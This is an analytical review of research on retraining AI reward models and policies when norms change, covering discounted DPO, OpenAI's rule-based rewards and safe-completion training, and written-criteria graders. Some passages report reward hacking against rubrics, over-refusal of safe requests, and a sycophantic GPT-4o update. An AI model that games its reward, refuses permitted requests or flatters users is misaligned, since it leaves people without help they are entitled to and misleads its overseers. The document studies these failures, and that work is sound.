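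The teachers' mistakes are only a small part of the explanation. Le and colleagues also trained the large models directly on the original labels. These are the results for Llama on the helpfulness datasets:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic's data | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic's data | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
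| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

In every column, the model trained on the dataset's own labels did best. Training on HelpSteer3 instead of Anthropic's data lowered the score on Anthropic's test by nearly 12 points, although both sets of labels were meant to reward helpfulness. Across all the datasets and both model families, using another dataset's original labels lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points. Replacing the original labels with the small model's labels lowered them by another 1.2 points in the simplest version of the method.

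Le and colleagues say that prompts, response styles, annotation procedures and preferences all change together in their experiments, so the whole 5.2 points cannot be attributed to a different norm. HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long as Anthropic's on average, and its preferred responses are about seven times as long. Several annotators graded each HelpSteer3 pair, GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings, and Anthropic's crowdworkers chose one of two responses.

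Factors other than norms can also have a large effect on these figures, as the harmlessness results show. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test, a Llama model trained on that dataset's own labels scored 89.3%, while one trained on RAIL scored 96.5% with less than a third as much training data. If only norms mattered, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's labels should have scored higher, so the datasets must differ in some other important way, such as the quality of their labels.

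Le and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage with a method called ANCHOR, which penalises the student for letting its internal representation of a response drift far from that of the original pretrained model. This is meant to preserve general knowledge about text that training on a single dataset might otherwise overwrite. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, and it cut the additional drop caused by the small model's labels from 1.2 points to 0.2. It did not remove the 5.2-point drop that remained even with the original labels. In the Qwen experiment, the ANCHOR student did slightly better than its teacher on HelpSteer3, the dataset it was trained on, but 2.6 points worse on Anthropic's data, and none of the penalty strengths they tried fixed this. Preserving general knowledge does not enable a reward model to predict which of two reasonable answers a new group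 of annotators will prefer.

### Reversing the labels partway through

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to isolating a change of norm. In the main experiments, the researchers randomly assigned existing pairs of prompts and responses to 100 time steps, then used one automated scorer to label the early pairs and another to label the later ones. Random assignment kept the kinds of prompts and responses the same before and after the switch, so only the standard changed.

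Their method, non-stationary DPO, keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but lets the scores change over time, so that response A has the score r_t(A) at time t. The aim is to learn the scores for the present, time T, from comparisons made earlier. The method doesn't assume that preferences change in any particular way, but counts older comparisons less. If annotators preferred A_i to B_i at time t_i, the loss is

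$$L=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_T(A_i)-r_T(B_i))}}$$

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and r_T is DPO's implied reward. At γ = 0.95, the newest comparisons have a weight of 1, and those 50 steps older have a weight of about 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

In one experiment, Son and colleagues used 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and two existing reward models as scorers. PairRM labelled the pairs before the switch, and ArmoRM labelled those after it and the test pairs. The switch came at step 51, 66 or 81. This table shows how a discount of 0.95, the one they used, changes the balance between old and new labels:

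| Switch at step | New labels as a share of all labels | New labels' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

Even when the switch comes as late as step 81, the new labels have most of the weight. Ordinary DPO weights every label equally, so in that case four fifths of its training signal comes from the old scorer.

Son and colleagues varied the share of pairs on which the two scorers disagreed from 50% to 100%. When the disagreement was large and the switch came late, ordinary DPO learned the old standard and trailed the discounted version by up to about 20 percentage points. The discounted version stayed above 50% accuracy throughout, so it had moved towards the new standard, though it had not necessarily learned it well.

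When the scorers disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, discounting did about as well as ordinary DPO, partly because fewer labels were out of date. If the scorers disagree on half the pairs and the switch comes at step 51, only about a quarter of the training labels are wrong by the new standard, and ordinary DPO can treat them as noise. A real change of norm might reverse far fewer labels across a whole dataset, but nearly all the labels on one subject, such as toxic chemicals. The experiment spread the disagreements at random, so it doesn't show how well discounting handles that case.

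In a separate experiment, Son and colleagues switched the standard from helpfulness to safety. They took prompts and responses from Anthropic's harmlessness data and scored them with two of ArmoRM's outputs, helpfulness before the switch and safety after it. The two scores ranked the responses differently in 70%, 80% or 90% of pairs, depending on the condition. Discounting beat ordinary DPO in all three conditions, and its advantage grew as the switch came later and left fewer new labels.

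The researchers gave the method a considerable advantage in this experiment, however. For a switch at step s, they set the discount to

$$\gamma=1-\frac{\ln 100}{100-s}$$

With this setting, every label from before the switch gets a weight below 1%. The method therefore used the date of the switch to discard the earlier labels almost entirely. A developer that rewrites its instructions also knows the date of the change and could drop the affected labels itself. Discounting would be more useful when annotators' expectations shift without anyone deciding that they should.

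Son and colleagues also tested gradual changes. When the labels moved slowly from the helpfulness scorer to the safety scorer, discounting beat ordinary DPO by over ten percentage points. Another test used survey questions on global issues, with answers that shifted from opinions typical of Americans to those typical of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Models trained with discounting ranked more than 60% of test pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.

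Another experiment left the weights alone and added the time step to each prompt. In principle, this lets the model distinguish old judgments from new ones, but it made no meaningful difference on the survey questions. The test used step 101, which did not appear in training, so the model would have had to learn that higher numbers meant newer opinions.

### The cost of discounting

Discounting older comparisons loses information if preferences have not changed. At γ = 0.95, 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over 100 steps give an estimate about as precise as 3,900 equally weighted ones. Son and colleagues ran their UltraFeedback experiment without a switch in preferences and found that the discounted method matched ordinary DPO. They conclude that a developer can safely use the discounted method without knowing whether preferences have drifted.

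That conclusion may not hold for rare requests. Losing three fifths of the effective data hardly matters if thousands of comparisons support the same preference. In the earlier cleaning-products example, only 32 of 10,000 comparisons were between partial compliance and a full answer, and discounting would leave the equivalent of about 12. An average over 500 test pairs would probably not reveal the effect of this reduction.

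A wide range of discounts also worked in a small simulation that used artificial features in place of text. The true preference changed gradually between steps 34 and 66, and every discount from 0.5 to 0.97 gave more than 80% accuracy, although lower values needed more training. An alternative that used only the most recent comparisons worked best when its window covered just the 33 or so steps since the change, and got worse when the window reached further back.

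Son and colleagues also prove a bound on regret for policies that depend on a fixed set of features in a simple way. It shrinks with the number of comparisons n in proportion to n^(−1/4), whereas standard methods that assume fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four. The discount they use in the proof is

$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

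Here d is the number of features and B is an upper limit on the total change in preferences. More change requires heavier discounting, but a developer would have to know B in advance.

None of these experiments measured what the trained policies wrote. Son and colleagues checked only whether the implied reward ranked two given responses correctly, which it can do even if the policy still refuses most of the time. The helpfulness and safety experiment also reused responses from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which has few good replies to harmful requests.

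An automated scorer switches to a new norm completely from one step to the next and never misreads its instructions. When a norm is revised in practice, human annotators may keep some of their old habits, and may disagree about borderline requests that the new instructions don't cover.

### Which old judgments to keep

Another line of research, continual learning, studies models that train on a sequence of tasks. Le and colleagues describe its usual aim as preserving performance on tasks the model has already seen. When a developer changes its norm, that aim is right only for subjects the new norm doesn't affect.

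One technique of this kind, L2-SP, penalises changes to a model's parameters. Le and colleagues compared it with ANCHOR in their Llama experiment with HelpSteer3. The L2-SP setting that did best on UltraFeedback beat the teacher by 9.0 points on that dataset but by only 4.2 on Anthropic's data, while ANCHOR beat the teacher by 7.9 and 8.2. Both methods keep the model close to its pretrained state. If a developer instead kept a reward model close to the version trained under the old norm, the penalty would preserve outdated judgments along with good ones.

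Discounting by age weakens old judgments that are still correct as well as outdated ones. Son and colleagues' formula could use a different discount for each subject, with γ close to 1 for poetry and much lower for chemicals. The developer would then need to record the subject of each comparison as well as its date, and decide in advance which subjects the new norm affects.

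## Experiments with rewards built from written rules

Some researchers have proposed stating the norm in written rules that an AI model applies during training, instead of relying on recorded comparisons. A developer could then change the norm by editing the rules and start the next round of training without new human labels.

How much work this saves depends on where in the training process a developer uses the text. The developer can turn it into rules that contribute to the reward, give it to a reward model along with each response, or train the policy on it.

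### How rule-based rewards work

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that OpenAI developed partly because human safety labels can become outdated when guidelines change. Labels can also fail to reflect the instructions given to annotators. In one of the paper's experiments, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US.

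The method has six steps:

1. The developer writes a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which assigns a type of response to each category. The experiments used three types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. A soft refusal, used for self-harm, declines with sympathy and encourages the user to seek help. "Comply" means answering the request.
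2. The developer breaks these written policies into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology". OpenAI used 21.
3. A language model called the grader reads each response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
4. Rules combine the propositions into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". The grader's probabilities for the relevant propositions, multiplied together and rescaled, give the probability of each class.
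5. A linear formula turns all these probabilities into a rule score.
6. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives the rule score on top of the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

For a prompt p and a response c, the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c)=R_{\text{helpfulness}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. There are only 18 to 23 weights for each type of response. To fit them, OpenAI had a model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, then minimised the average of

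$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(p,c_{\text{worse}})-R_{\text{total}}(p,c_{\text{better}})\big)$$

This loss is zero when the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category seemed to be enough.

### From a hard refusal to an answer

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products make a toxic gas when mixed, and a cautious content policy treats this as a request for criminal advice. The behaviour policy then calls for a hard refusal. An ideal response must apologise, say that the assistant can't help, and add nothing else. If the grader gives these three propositions probabilities of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.95, their product is 0.92, so the response is very likely ideal.

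With invented scores, and treating the grader as certain, three possible responses might compare as follows:

| Response | Helpfulness score | Class | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief apology and refusal | 0.5 | Ideal | +2.0 | 2.5 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.7 | Unacceptable | 0 | 0.7 |
| Answer that names the products | 2.0 | Disallowed | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The helpfulness score alone would favour the answer, but the rule score ranks it last and separates each response from the next by more than the required one point.

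Now suppose the developer decides that the assistant should answer this question. Rules for complying already exist, so the developer does not have to write any, but it does have to make several other changes:

| Part of the system | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Content policy | Move the question out of the category for criminal advice |
| Training prompts | Change the response type of similar prompts from hard refusal to comply |
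| Instructions to the grader | Stop counting the names of the products as disallowed content |
| Hand-labelled test responses | Correct the affected labels and check the grader again |
| Synthetic comparisons | Make the full answer the ideal response, then refit the weights |
| Example answers for the policy to imitate | Replace the refusals with answers |
| Policy | Train it again |

Developers can easily overlook the grader's instructions. If they changed only the response type, the grader would still flag disallowed content in every full answer, and training could keep discouraging the response they now want.

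The helpfulness reward model can stay as it is. It already scores the full answer 1.5 points above the brief refusal, so the rule score needs to add little. A change from answering to refusing would depend much more on the rules, because the rule score would have to outweigh that 1.5-point difference.

Partial compliance would take more work. OpenAI's rules include the proposition that a response answers at least part of the request, but none of the classes for hard refusals or for complying use it. Soft refusals require it, but they also require a sympathetic apology and encouragement to seek help, which would be odd in a reply about bleach. A developer that wanted the assistant to explain the danger without giving quantities would need a fourth type of response and probably a new proposition about quantities and steps. It would also need new hand-labelled responses to check that the grader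 could apply the new rules.

### What OpenAI's experiments measured

OpenAI's researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to test and adjust the grader's instructions. The grader's average accuracy on these labels rose with model size: 43.78% for the smallest model they tried, then 68.05%, 74.84%, and 93.63% for the largest. The method therefore needed few human labels but a very capable grader.

With a weak grader, the reward was also more likely to misrank responses when a request called for an answer than when it called for a refusal. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked another response above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons where the ideal response was an answer, and in 5% where it was a hard refusal. With the largest, both figures were below 2%. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests. Even the largest grader was least accurate, at 83%, when judging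 whether a response fully complied, the judgment a more permissive norm depends on most.

Mu and colleagues compared three large policies. The first had only helpfulness data, the second also had safety comparisons from human annotators, and the third used the rule score. Researchers judged whether each response was safe and whether it refused a safe request, without knowing which model had written it. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two results, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything or by answering everything. For a separate set of unsafe requests, the last column gives the share of responses that an automated moderation model judged safe.

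| Policy | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 | Safe responses, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 73.7% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.0% |
| Rule score | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.9% |

The rule score gave the best balance, but its F1 lead over the helpfulness-only policy is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the difference. The researchers judged only 70 requests that called for a hard refusal. The separate test, with 790 unsafe requests, shows a much clearer gain in safety. The policy trained on human labels was the safest in both tests but also refused more safe requests than any other policy.

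That policy was a second attempt. The first refused every safe request in the evaluation. Annotators were told to collect varied responses, but only a third of the data for safe requests included a refusal marked as bad. Across the safety data, good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. Safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's data, but the imbalance still caused these refusals. OpenAI fixed the problem by replacing one poor response to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50.

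A rule score does not depend on whether a dataset contains similar examples. Whenever the policy refuses a safe request during training, the grader can penalise the refusal directly.

### Whether anyone edited a rule

OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since launching GPT-4, and that developers can add or change rules "without the need for extensive retraining". The reward is quick to update, but the rule score affects the policy only during training. The policy would therefore still refuse the cleaning-products question until its next round of reinforcement learning.

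Mu and colleagues trained models under one set of written rules and argued that the rules would be easy to change. They published no experiment in which they edited a rule, retrained the model and measured the effect on the behaviour that rule covers or on other behaviour.

In their most relevant test, they trained a medium-sized policy with a reward model that had learned from outdated human safety labels, then repeated the training with the rule score added. F1 rose from 87.7 to 94.2, about the same score as a rule-based policy trained without outdated data. The share of hard refusals in the ideal style rose from 0% to 75%. The rule score therefore largely overrode the outdated reward model, which is encouraging for developers that can't relabel all their data.

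It is less clear whether safety or over-refusal improved. Mu and colleagues write that the rules made the policy safer and cut over-refusal by 10%. But their detailed figures for the medium-sized policies seem to have the safety and over-refusal columns swapped, since they show the policy trained on human labels as the least safe and least prone to over-refusal. If the columns are exchanged, F1 stays the same, but the figures show that the rules raised safety by about 11 points and barely changed over-refusal.

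### Reward models that read their criteria

Rule-based rewards require a developer to design propositions, classes and weights. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward model that takes the norm as ordinary text. The model takes a principle such as "prefer clear, concise language without jargon", a prompt and a list of responses, then generates reasoning about the responses and scores each one. With a different principle, the same model should rank the same responses differently.

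The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a benchmark called RABench, which they built as follows:

1. They took prompts from an existing benchmark, covering chat, code, mathematics and safety.
2. Ten language models each tried to answer a prompt in line with a given principle.
3. Four other models or versions, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored and ranked the answers by how well they followed it.
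4. An algorithm looked for the longest ranking in which enough of the judges, for example three of the four, supported every pairwise order.
5. Two people checked each ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted.

This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. A similar process without the human check produced about 4,000 rankings, which Yu and colleagues used to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mostly on how closely the model's scores and ranking matched the judges' consensus. Confusing an excellent response with a poor one lowered the reward more than confusing two similar ones.

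| Model | Accuracy on RABench pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| Best conventional reward model tested | 71.4% |
| RewardAnything without reasoning | 73.9% |
| RewardAnything trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |

A small model thus learned to apply unseen principles almost as well as GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because it contributed to the consensus that set the correct answers. RewardAnything also had an advantage because its training labels came from the same kind of consensus.

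The version given no principles still ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly, so in most pairs the response that followed the principle better was probably also better by ordinary standards. A harder test is needed for a change of norm, one where the reward model ranks the same responses under two opposed principles and has to reverse its ranking. Most of the benchmark's principles concern style and presentation, so the results provide little evidence about a switch from refusal to partial compliance.

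Yu and colleagues came closer to this in a case study on safety. They gave their reward model, RewardAnything, one written principle that favoured refusing harmful requests, answering safe ones, and declining gently with an alternative when refusal was necessary. They then trained a Qwen3-8B policy on 2,000 prompts, using only RewardAnything's rewards and no new preference labels. The policy wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests than both the original model and one trained with a conventional reward model. It still refused most unsafe requests, and more of its refusals offered alternatives. The written norm therefore changed the policy's behaviour, but the researchers did not rewrite the principle and train again.

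*RLBFF* (2025) tests reward models that take written criteria as input, using a benchmark built from human annotations of specific faults, such as repetition or missing information. Each pair contains one response that meets the stated principle and one that doesn't. Some models have to choose correctly in both orders of presentation.

### Criteria that contradict a grader's training

A grader has already learned what a good response looks like before it receives any rules. If it learned that mentioning toxic gas is unsafe, it may keep applying that old norm and marking such answers as unsafe after the developer edits the rules.

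Experiments have found that written criteria influence graders' verdicts, but unreliably. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave AI judges the same record of an AI agent's actions under a strict written policy and a lenient one. Switching policies reversed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction, so the judges were clearly using the text. But rewording a policy without changing its meaning reversed verdicts to a comparable degree. A developer who saw verdicts change after editing a policy could not tell how much of the change came from the new norm rather than the new wording.

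*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports less flexibility. Giving judges a definition of safety changed their accuracy by no more than 0.02. That alone is not a serious problem, because the researchers expected the definition to match what the judges had already learned. It is more worrying that the judges struggled when the researchers changed the definition. The two studies are compatible if a new text shifts many verdicts in the right direction but leaves others as they were after training.

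The most direct way to contradict a criterion is to reverse it, as Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took 1,000 medical conversations, each with a criterion for a good reply, and had a language model write the opposite criterion. A reply that met the first should fail the second, but the judge, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of replies written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

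Not all of this is evidence that the judge favors an older norm. When Bagaria and colleagues instead kept the criterion the same and replaced a reply that met it with one that broke it, the judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs. The judge was poor at responding to changes in general, and some of the model-written reversals may have been faulty despite a manual check.

Training can make a grader more responsive to changes in its criteria. In *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), changing one criterion shifted a generative reward model's preference towards the response the new criterion favoured by an average of 4.58 in log-odds, enough to move a model from 50% to 99% confidence. By the later part of the model's reasoning, changing the criterion had a much larger effect than rewording it.

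Fine-tuning a grader on one written policy can make it less able to follow others. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained models to flag unsafe images under one of five written policies, then tested them under all five. After ordinary fine-tuning on the most permissive policy, a model called every image safe and scored 0% under the other four. Reinforcement learning reduced the problem but did not remove it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that existing image models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow a changed written policy. Training on paired examples near the boundary of what was allowed made them better at following it.

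These results suggest that developers should train graders on several conflicting norms, so that a grader can tell which one applies only by reading the text. However, most of the 2026 experiments tested general models given instructions, and a reward model trained to read criteria, such as RewardAnything, might do better. OpenAI's use of narrow propositions also leaves less room for previously learned norms to affect grading, because some propositions, such as whether a response contains an apology, depend little on the norm. Whether a response contains disallowed content still depends heavily on it.

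Before training a policy, a developer can test the grader on pairs of responses whose ranking differs between the old and new rules. Average accuracy on a general test would not reveal a failure on these pairs, because most judgments stay the same after the rules are edited.

### What the rules leave undecided

A written policy may also leave some cases undecided. For example, a policy that requires responses to be helpful and safe does not determine whether partial compliance is better than a refusal. The grader has to decide which requirement takes priority, and may rely on an older norm to do so.

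Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested what judges do in this position. They gave six open models, acting as judges, the exact results of comparing two responses on five criteria. The judges could pick a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise they had to answer that the rules did not decide. They were told not to count which response won more criteria.

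All six judge models decided every clear case correctly. On 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, they picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. In 577 cases, a judge chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, and all 577 choices followed the majority rule that the judges had been told not to use.

Models that reasoned before answering almost stopped breaking the rule, with two violations in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning could not establish which criteria took priority when the text didn't rank them. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol actual responses and criteria that didn't specify a trade-off, it failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

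The remedy is to write down which aim takes priority. Yu and colleagues tested RewardAnything on pairs where a short correct answer competed with a long wrong one. Principles that put correctness above length gave accuracies of about 82%, while principles that treated the two as equally important gave notably worse results. Listing two aims without ranking them sometimes worked worse than the vague instruction that good responses are preferred. If a developer prefers a safe explanation to a refusal on the cleaning-products question, and a refusal to a response with quantities and steps, it should therefore state that order in its principles.

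Even complete criteria can reward the wrong thing once a policy trains against them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a reward adds up separate criteria, a policy raises its score most readily by meeting the easy ones. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as a correct medical decision. OpenAI's rule score is also a sum, although propositions may count differently depending on its fitted weights and classes.

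*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found large gains on criteria that reward a response for including something, while scores on criteria that penalise faults stayed flat or declined. The analysis is correlational, but it suggests a risk in using rubrics to train partial compliance. A model might learn to satisfy "Explains the danger", perhaps with a stock disclaimer, without getting better at satisfying "Contains no quantities or steps".

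Graders also give credit for information that is not in the response. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions and found that the reward rose while the answers met fewer criteria, as judged by a panel of evaluators. In some cases, the grader had given a high score for missing information. This is over-optimisation again, but against a written text instead of old human labels. Editing the text would not fix it, because the grader is applying the text incorrectly.

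### Training the policy on the text

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early way to train from written norms. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes it, a model criticises and revises its own responses against a list of principles. An AI annotator also uses the principles to compare responses, and those comparisons train a reward model. If the principles changed, a developer could regenerate the comparisons without human annotators but would still have to retrain the reward model and the policy.

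Mu and colleagues object that the principles were too general. An instruction to choose the less harmful response leaves the AI annotator to decide what counts as harmful. They also argue that turning instructions into comparisons can lose information, as OpenAI's own human data had shown.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, trains the assistant itself to use the written rules. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant rules, reasoning about how they apply. A grader that can also read the rules selects good examples. OpenAI then trains the assistant on the selected reasoning and answers, with the rules removed from the prompts so that it has to recall them. Finally, OpenAI trains the assistant with reinforcement learning, using a grader that sees the rules.

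This gives the policy reasons as well as verdicts, which may help with requests that the examples do not cover. The policy also learns the norm itself, so a developer who edits the norm has to produce new examples and train again, or the policy may keep reasoning from the old version.

The written rules have changed considerably. An AI annotator told to choose the less harmful response would probably rank a refusal above partial compliance on the cleaning-products question. Given the warning about unhelpful responses in Anthropic's 2026 constitution, the annotator would often reverse that ranking. The February 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, encouraged thoughtful answers on sensitive topics while still ruling out detailed instructions for building a bomb. In its later safe-completion training, OpenAI focused more on whether the answer was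 safe than on whether the request was.

Anthropic's new constitution also relies more on judgment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* quotes its reasoning that clear rules are predictable but can go wrong in situations their writers did not foresee, while judgment can adapt. The paper concludes that this approach should, in principle, cope better with changing circumstances. However, it also makes norms harder to revise. A developer who edits a rule about product names can check whether the grader applies it, but one who edits a passage about weighing a user's needs against possible harm will have a harder time predicting which responses should change.

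### Getting the policy to produce the new responses

A written norm does not remove the inertia of a policy that almost always refuses.

OpenAI's answer was to have a model write examples of the ideal response and train the policy to imitate them before reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues tested the examples and the rule score separately on medium-sized policies. This table shows how often the policy gave a hard refusal in the ideal style when one was called for:

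| Examples of ideal responses | Reward in reinforcement learning | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Helpfulness and rules | 0% | 62% |
| Yes | Helpfulness and rules | 56% | 77% |
| Yes | Helpfulness only | 56% | 0% |

The examples helped, and the policy trained without them also refused more safe requests. But once reinforcement learning began with a reward that was not based on the rules, the ideal refusals disappeared. A developer that updates its example answers but keeps an old reward model could lose the new behaviour in the same way.

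The rule score also raised a policy's share of ideal refusals in the test from zero to a majority. This may be partly because the score rewards parts of a response separately, so a policy that apologises but then lectures the user can improve one step at a time. Hard refusals are also short and formulaic, and the experiment did not test whether a policy trained to refuse could learn to write a useful reply about toxic gas that leaves out the dangerous detail.

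## Two changes of norm in ChatGPT

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to write that kind of reply. It had adopted a new norm for risky requests and changed its written policy, example answers and reward to match. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI did not intend this change, and its written policy discouraged sycophancy both before and after the update.

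### From judging requests to judging answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. This worked badly for dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful uses. In one example, a user asked for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge remotely. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained this way, gave a full answer with figures. When the researchers reworded the request to sound slightly more malicious, o3 refused, although both versions asked for the same information.

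OpenAI's old written policy required the model to refuse requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, or for anything that looked too much like them. The new policy instead restricts responses, forbidding those that would make a harmful act materially easier. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for wrongdoing can all do that, but general information usually does not. For example, the model may now describe how car thieves work, as long as it gives only a broad overview of well-known methods.

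Intent still matters if the user states a wish to do harm, because the model must then refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. For example, if a user asks how cleaning products produce toxic gas, the model should explain the danger without giving quantities or steps. If the user adds that they want to use the gas on a neighbour, the model should refuse.

### New demonstrations and a new reward

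The method, called safe-completion training, builds on deliberative alignment. Previously, the prompt used to generate the example answers told the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI used three types of response:

- A direct answer, if the request is harmless.
- A safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but does not forbid it.
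- A refusal with redirection, which gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives, if the model cannot safely answer any part of the request.

A safe completion is a form of partial compliance, which a policy trained to refuse would probably have produced too rarely without these demonstrations.

During reinforcement learning, each response to a safety-related prompt receives the reward

$$r=h\times s$$

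Here s is a safety score from 0 to 1. A response that follows the policy perfectly scores 1, a severe or definite violation scores 0, and a borderline, minor violation scores in between. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or offering a safe alternative that serves the user's goals.

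With invented scores, five replies to the question about toxic gas might compare as follows:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Explanation of the danger and the first aid | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| The same explanation with one risky detail | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Full answer with quantities and steps | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

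If the old norm called for a refusal here, a reward for refusing correctly would give the first two replies the same score and discourage the third.

OpenAI's earlier rule-based rewards added a safety score to a helpfulness score, so a sufficiently helpful answer could in principle make up for a violation. Multiplying the scores prevents this when the safety score is 0, but not when a violation is minor. If a small extra detail lowered the explanation's safety score from 1 to 0.9 and raised its helpfulness score from 0.7 to 0.8, its reward would rise from 0.70 to 0.72. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for strict adherence to the safety policy, but the reward achieves this only if the safety score falls steeply near the boundary. The reward is also 0 for every severe or definite violation, however dangerous.

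Yuan and colleagues do not say what judgments OpenAI used to train the models that produce the two scores, so it is unclear how much of its old preference data OpenAI relabelled, discarded or kept.

### The controlled experiment

To isolate the effect of the method, OpenAI trained two models similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One learned to refuse and the other learned to give safe completions. They had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training. OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

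The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had each model answer each prompt four times. An AI grader judged whether each response was safe under OpenAI's policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. A separate grading prompt sorted the requests by intent. This sorting tended to be cautious, so some requests in the malicious group were arguably dual-use.

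| Intent of the request | Safe completions against refusals, controlled pair | GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety; small gain in helpfulness | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer; small gain in helpfulness | 9 percentage points safer; more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety; over 1.0 point more helpful | 10 percentage points safer; much more helpful |

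GPT-5 Thinking and o3 differ in architecture, training data and general ability, any of which could affect safety. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic and less deceptive, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The production comparison therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from safe completions.

The controlled pair supports the claim about dual-use requests, since the model trained on safe completions was safer there too. It does not support the same claim about malicious requests, where safety stayed about the same overall. Safety fell slightly for requests about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were less severe. They suggest that the method works especially well for stronger models, which could explain GPT-5's ten-point gain. GPT-5's other differences from o3 could explain the gain just as well, and only a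 comparison with a refusal-trained GPT-5 would show which explanation is right.

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests could have occurred even if malicious users didn't get what they wanted. On the grader's scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and a partial answer or useful alternative scores 3. A model can gain one or two points by adding advice or an alternative to its refusals, which the new reward encourages. The averages also leave out unsafe responses, so each model's average covers a different set of replies.

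OpenAI checked these results with human reviewers, who did not see its written policy. Three to five people judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour.

| Measure | Refusals, controlled | Safe completions, controlled | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

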